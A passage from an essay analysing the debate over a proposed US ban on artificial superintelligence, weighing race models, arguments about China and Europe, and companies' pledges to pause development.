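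The first part of this argument in effect places advanced AI in the innovation zone, but a speculative risk is not necessarily small. If a disaster's harm to outsiders would be 99 times the prize, skipping precautions at s = 1.5 is worthwhile overall only when the probability of disaster is below about 0.3%, and uncertainty alone does not show that the probability is that low. Castro also supports safety research and testing alongside development, so the statement is an argument against stopping AI rather than against requiring precautions.

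The point about China has more support in the models. In a short race, making only one of two risky developers safe lets the other win and leaves the expected harm unchanged. In Gan's model, too, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Sanders and Casar would respond by seeking international agreements and using export controls, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. Without such an agreement, Castro's objection to a purely American ban remains serious.

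The policy analyst Adam Thierer extended the complaint to ordinary regulation, telling a House committee that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". There is evidence that the GDPR discouraged new apps in one app store, but it is too narrow to support a claim about an entire sector.

J.B. Branch (2025) of the consumer group Public Citizen told Congress that it is a "false premise that regulation and competitiveness are mutually exclusive". Branch points to discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud as harms that AI already causes, and argues that a lack of early safeguards did not make earlier technologies, from railroads to pharmaceuticals, progress faster. Studies of product liability suggest that whether regulation and competitiveness are compatible depends on how strict the rule is, since moderate liability was associated with more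 research and very high liability with less.

Casar adds that letting companies base safety commitments on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause development if their systems outgrew their safeguards. These promises are a better argument for enforcement than for a ban, because a law could make them binding without outlawing systems that comply with them.

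The disagreement over the ban is only partly between industry and its critics. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the ban, while the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called for "a more measured approach".

Trump, who opposes international control of AI, told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In Han and colleagues' model, a prize of that kind creates the dilemma zone. If Trump is right about the prize, the case for leaving developers alone is weaker, at least where a rule could bind their rivals too.
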